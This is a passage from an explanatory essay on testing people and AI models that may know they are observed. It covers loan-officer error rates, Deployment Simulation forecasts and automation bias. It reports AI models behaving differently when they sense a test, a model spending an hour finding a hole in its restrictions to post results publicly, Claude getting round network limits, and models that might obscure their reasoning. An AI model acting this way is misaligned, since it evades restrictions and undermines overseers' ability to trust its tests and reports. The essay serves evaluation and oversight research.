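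The motives behind the behaviour are harder to compare. Tetlock assumes in his model that people want approval. An AI model that follows its grader might value approval for its own sake, or might pursue it to protect some other aim. Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave this open in their definition. Neither description may fit, and the AI model may have picked up a habit because it scored well. The experiments measure how strongly behaviour depends on a belief, so a motive would have to be established in some other way.

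A loan officer also has a reputation to protect, because her supervisor will still remember a careless file next month. The minister's advisers misreport their evidence because the minister will remember who was wrong. A model usually starts each conversation with no memory of the last one, so it has no reputation to protect in that sense. But its developer does act on test results, and models can respond to what they read about such consequences. In one of OpenAI's tests, researchers told the model either that a high score would prevent its release or that a low score would. During o3's training, remarks about being in a test became more common only with the high-score warning. This shows that a stated consequence affects what a model writes within a single task, but not that the model has a lasting concern for what anyone thinks of it.

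The largest difference between people and models may be how much of their history consists of grading. Most people make most of their choices without anyone marking them, so a researcher can study how review changes their ordinary behaviour. A model trained by reinforcement learning does many graded tasks before it is put to real use. Feng and colleagues followed the OLMo 3 family of models through three stages of training and found that the models remarked on being tested about equally often after the first two stages, but much more often after the third, which used reinforcement learning. Heidari and colleagues, who studied the same family, found that the models already distinguished tests from conversations internally before any of these stages. Grading may therefore teach models to use a distinction that they had already learned from ordinary text.

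Kennedy suspected that auditors who are used to review stay careful out of habit even when nobody will review them. Constant grading might have a similar effect on models and leave little difference between tests and real use, though the six models that Hsu and Arnesen compared differed a great deal. De Quidt and colleagues could assume that each participant had a natural action, unaffected by any wish to please, but a model shaped by graders may not have one.

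## How to evaluate people and AI systems that know they are observed

Before a bank tests a loan officer, it has to decide what it wants to predict: how she will judge loans under the review she will actually face, how she would judge them with no review, or how well she can judge them at her best. A test suited to one of these will usually give a misleading answer about the other two.

To predict how an employee will work under a planned review, a bank should use the same review in the test. If a supervisor will read one file in five and question her about it on Fridays, he should do the same during the test. A stricter supervisor, or one who reads every file, would make her more careful during the test than she will be later.

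To learn how an employee decides when nobody will check her decisions, a bank has to measure decisions that she believes nobody will check. It needs this measurement if it may stop having a supervisor review her work, or if the supervisor will never see part of it.

A bank that wants to know how well an employee can spot forgeries should tell her exactly what it is testing and give her time and a reason to try. If she misses a forged bank statement after a warning that some are forged, she is very unlikely to spot one on a busy day. If she finds it, the bank still doesn't know whether she will look for forgeries in her usual work. Developers of AI models also have to choose between testing ability and testing usual behaviour. They need a model's best attempt to learn whether it could break into a computer, but its usual behaviour to learn whether it will respect a customer's restrictions.

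### An example with two error rates

Suppose the bank randomly divides 2,000 applications into two equal piles. The officer knows that the supervisor will read every file in one pile and believes nobody will read the other. Checkers who don't know which pile a file came from then look for mistakes, such as a misread account. They find 60 in the reviewed pile and 100 in the other, so the error rates are 6% and 10%, and the observation gap for errors is minus 4 percentage points.

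Chance could account for part of that difference. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06\times0.94}{1000}+\frac{0.10\times0.90}{1000}}\approx0.012$$

or 1.2 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the data are consistent with review lowering the error rate by anything from 1.6 to 6.4 points. With only 100 files in each pile, the same rates would give an interval from a rise of 3.5 points to a fall of 11.5, and the bank could not tell whether review helped at all. The formula also treats every file as a separate piece of evidence. If ten officers had decided the files, some more careless than others, the true uncertainty about officers in general would probably be larger.

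Now suppose the supervisor will review 20% of files in use. If the officer knows which ones, the bank can expect an error rate of

$$0.2\times6\%+0.8\times10\%=9.2\%$$

provided that the reviewed files are no harder than the others. If she doesn't know which ones, every file carries a 20% chance of review, and the bank has never measured how she behaves in that situation. The answer depends on how she responds to the chance.

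| Her response to a 20% chance of review | Error rate |
|---|---|
| As careful as if review were certain | 6% |
| Errors fall in proportion to the chance | 9.2% |
| Too small a chance to bother about | 10% |

The sawmill owner who ignored any inspection rate below one day in four would be in the last row, and an anxious officer might be in the first. The bank therefore needs another test. It tells the officer that each file has a 20% chance of review, then reviews 20% at random. Because she can't tell which files the supervisor will read, the mistakes in those files are a fair sample of her mistakes in all the files.

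### Ways of measuring the gap

*Covert measurement* comes closest to showing what people do when they think nobody will check. It works only while they keep believing that, which is hard to ensure in a hospital whose staff know about covert audits. Measuring the effect of observation also requires comparing covert results with open results from similar cases. A hospital that audits openly by day and covertly by night can't separate the effect of observation from the effect of the night shift.

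The bank can avoid deception by randomising what it tells people about review and then doing what it said, as it did with the two piles. It can ask each officer afterwards what she expected, to check whether she noticed and believed the announcement. Officers who receive different announcements may discuss them, so it is safer to give everyone in a branch the same one, although the bank will then need many branches.

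*Unannounced sampling of ordinary work* means drawing finished files at random, without warning. The officer cannot prepare, and the files are as dull or difficult as usual. The sample shows how she works under whatever review she already expects, but not how much of her care depends on that expectation. It also misses anything that leaves no trace in the file, such as a telephone call she decided not to make.

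A researcher can also *vary the apparent purpose of the test*. The bank could give similar files to three groups of officers, telling one group that it is studying speed, another that it is studying accuracy, and the third that it is studying the layout of the form. If the groups have similar error rates, guesses about the purpose probably matter little. If the rates differ, the bank knows that the results depend on what officers think the test is for, but not which group behaved normally. Under its assumptions, the bounding method gives limits on the normal error rate.

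With AI models, a developer can easily change the stated purpose thousands of times. cheema uses the term *evaluation invariance* for how consistently a model behaves whether or not it believes it is being tested. If a model were fully invariant, recognising a test would not make the results invalid. But developers can only vary the beliefs they think of, and a model that behaves the same when told it is being tested may still respond to a cue that nobody planned.

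*Long observation* relies on people getting used to the observer. Suppose errors in openly reviewed files rise from 6% in the first week to 9% in the eighth. The officer may have stopped thinking about the supervisor, she may be tired, or the spring applications may be harder. A second group of files that she believes nobody will read helps to separate these explanations. If errors in that group stay at 10% throughout, fatigue and harder applications probably don't explain the rise. Even then, eight weeks of observation cannot show what she would do after a year.

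### Limits on testing people covertly

Covert measurement takes away a person's chance to refuse. US federal research rules let an ethics board waive consent only if, among other conditions, the study carries minimal risk, the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm participants' rights or welfare.

Employers who check their staff have to follow employment and privacy law, which differs between countries. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights accepted a Spanish supermarket's hidden cameras at its tills. The manager had good reason to suspect serious theft and filmed for ten days. The court added that the slightest suspicion of theft would not justify secret filming. A bank that only wants to know its average error rate would have a weaker case than the supermarket.

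The bank can often learn enough by gentler methods. It can remove the officers' names from old files, which it already has the right to read, and then rescore them. It can also tell staff that it may examine any file at any time, and promise to use the results only to calculate averages. Giving this notice is more honest than staying silent, but it changes what the bank measures, because everyone now knows a review is possible.

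Customers have interests too. If a hidden check finds that a baker lost his loan because of a mistake, the bank should correct it, even if the correction reveals the experiment to the officer. Invented applications avoid that problem but leave less time for real applicants. The bank should also decide beforehand what it will do if a check meant to measure averages uncovers fraud.

AI models raise fewer of these difficulties, and a developer can record everything a model does. The privacy problem instead concerns the people whose conversations the developer wants to use.

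### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI uses records of real conversations to test unreleased models, a method it calls Deployment Simulation. It takes conversations that users had with an earlier model and replaces that model's reply with one written by the new model. Automatic graders then measure the share of new replies that contain particular kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the result of a search. OpenAI uses this share to forecast how often the new model will misbehave in the same ways after release. Once the model is released, the same graders measure the same misbehaviour in real conversations, so anyone with the records can check the forecast.

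Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this on several models in the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used about 1.3 million conversations, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. They improved the method and revised the forecasts after the model's release, but before they looked at the real rates.

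According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. Across three releases, 13 rates of forbidden content, such as hateful or violent material, rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, compared with 7 for OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before.

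A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model did, did nearly as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer for 8. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, so it can't tell when to prefer the simulation.

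The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why such errors occurred, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the conversations were then the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from the artificial set-up or from chance. The set-up caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

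The replays seem to avoid most of the cues that reveal a test. When the researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each was a test, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests. Its stated reasons mostly concerned obvious features, such as exam-style questions.

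### When the model uses tools

An agent that edits files and runs commands is harder to replay, because each action depends on the results of earlier ones. OpenAI could not safely connect an unreleased model to live systems, because the model might cause the very damage the test was meant to forecast, so it used another AI model to simulate the systems' responses. If the agent deletes a file and a simulated response still lists it, the agent is no longer in a situation that could arise in real use.

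Williams and colleagues studied this problem using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed a judging model two endings to the same session, one real and one simulated by another model, and asked which was real. At first, the judge picked the simulated ending as real only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses, and read-only access to network services. The judge then picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, both models were based on GPT-5.4, and a more capable model might notice flaws that both had missed.

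The main forecasts also covered only one reply at a time, and some failures take much longer to develop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. The company had told it to post the results of a programming task only to an internal message board. The task's instructions called for a public posting, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its restrictions and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that step.

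OpenAI's existing tests had missed such failures. The company paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents and replayed some of the sessions with better safeguards. The model doesn't always attempt the same misbehaviour in a replay, because its choices are partly random and the replay doesn't perfectly reconstruct the original session. A single replay without misbehaviour is weak evidence that a safeguard works, so evaluators need to replay each session several times.

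Because outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's private records, Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Forecasts with this accuracy would be enough for an outsider to question a claim that some misbehaviour almost never happens, but not to dispute a modest change between two models.

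### Starting a test from a real session

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an audit of about 3,200 sessions, in which one AI model plays out a scenario to probe Claude and another scores what Claude does. Some sessions continue real ones from inside the company. In 163 of the scenarios, Claude had an especially good opportunity during the real session to undermine Anthropic or its safety work.

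Anthropic picked these sessions because they gave Claude an opportunity to misbehave, so the results are evidence of what Claude would do if tempted, not of how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. Anthropic treats the audit's scores as useful mainly for comparing models. To study ordinary behaviour, it monitors its employees' use of Claude, and it found attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses.

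In one of those cases, Claude had fetched a web page by a method that its instructions forbade. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that Claude was considering how a grader would see the action, although the session was not part of its training. Measurements of ordinary use may therefore still include some response to an imagined grader.

Using real material seems to make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, rate how likely each session was to be artificial. The model easily told fully invented sessions from real ones, but had more trouble with sessions that began with a real transcript and continued on a working computer. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because sessions of the second kind were almost entirely real text, with a few invented turns at the end. Anthropic also noted that a model with something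 to hide could give false ratings.

In a separate experiment, Anthropic gave the model that runs its audits access to real instructions, tool descriptions and code. A judge then found the audit more realistic than a genuine session in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%. If the two were indistinguishable, the figure would be 50%.

### Testing the person who checks the AI

Suppose the bank now has an AI model recommend a decision on every loan, and the officer approves or overrules each recommendation. Her supervisor wants to know whether she checks the recommendations before deciding. People who work with a generally reliable aid tend to let it replace their own checking, which psychologists call *automation bias*.

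Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment with 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. Half had an automatic aid that prompted them to respond to a gauge or a point on the map. They knew that the instruments were always right but the aid was not always right. The aid gave no prompt for 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average.

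The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. A supervisor who looked only at total accuracy would approve of the aid without learning that the students missed about 40% of the events it did not flag.

Suppose a bank's AI model is right about 940 of 1,000 loans. A loan officer who approves every recommendation without reading it is right 94% of the time. A careful officer who catches half of the 60 mistakes, but wrongly overrules 10 good recommendations, is right 96% of the time. Their accuracy differs by only two percentage points, although the careful officer catches 30 mistakes and the other catches none. The bank should therefore measure both the share of the model's mistakes that an officer catches and how many good recommendations the officer overrules.

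Holding the officer accountable seems an obvious remedy. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) proposed it and tried it on two groups of people. Wilkins's thesis on accountability and automation cites a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability can improve performance.

The effect of accountability was less clear in professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. But when the researchers looked back through the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors.

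Feeling accountable may have made those pilots careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Only random assignment could separate these explanations, and the randomly assigned part of the experiment showed no significant effect. Pilots are already accountable for their flying every day, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little, and Kennedy suspected the same of auditors. Wilkins remarks that surprisingly little research has examined accountability where people work with automation, so a bank would be unwise to rely on a warning to its officers without testing whether it makes them check more.

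The bank could run that test by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones and randomly varying what officers expect to answer for. The planted mistakes have to look like the model's own and be about as rare. If one file in five contains an obvious blunder, officers will start looking for them, and the bank will measure their best work instead of their usual work. A planted mistake must never reach a real customer, so someone has to stop the loan if the officer lets it through.

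If the supervisor asks for an explanation only when she overrules the model, agreeing becomes easier to defend, and she may let doubtful recommendations pass. He can reduce this pressure by also questioning her about a random sample of her agreements. For some files, the bank could hide the recommendation until she has written down her own decision. Comparing those files with the rest would show how much the recommendation influences her, though this would use up some of the time the AI model was meant to save.

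### Choosing what to look at, when to say so and which cases to draw

Showing reviewers more of the reasoning helps them catch things they would miss if they saw only the decision. Several of OpenAI's categories depend on it. A grader can tell that a model knowingly presented a false statement as true only if the model's private reasoning shows that it knew. Without that reasoning, the WildChat forecasts for such categories were off by an average factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, although the difference was not statistically significant. But people and models may start to write their reasoning for the reader. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may skip steps or learn to obscure what they intend. One precaution is to check part of the work without relying on the explanation, such as by recalculating the baker's cash flow from his accounts.

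The timing of an announcement involves a similar trade-off. If the loan officer hears about a review before she opens a file, she may read the file more carefully, which is good for that loan but hides her usual habits. If she hears only after deciding, the supervisor sees her usual work, but he can surprise her only a few times before she expects it. A bank that wants both careful reading and a record of usual habits should sample ordinary files before it announces any new review system, because it cannot recover that baseline later.

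The choice of cases determines whether a test is better at estimating averages or at finding disasters. A uniform random sample gives a fair estimate of the average but will probably miss anything rare. OpenAI says that its simulation cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Testing deliberately difficult cases finds such failures sooner, but the error rate among those cases is a poor estimate of the general rate.

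A reviewer can get some of both by sampling risky cases more heavily and then correcting for it. Suppose a bank makes 9,000 small loans and 1,000 large ones. It reviews 100 small loans and finds 5 mistakes, and reviews 400 large ones and finds 80. The raw error rate in the sample is 85 out of 500, or 17%. Weighting each kind of loan by its share of the bank's business gives

$$0.9\times5\%+0.1\times20\%=6.5\%$$

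The weights correct for how the bank chooses files, but not for how the officer responds to that choice. If she knows that large loans are 36 times as likely to be reviewed as small ones, she may take more care over the large ones and less over the small. The 6.5% is then a fair estimate of her error rate under this sampling plan, but it may not hold if the bank changes the plan.
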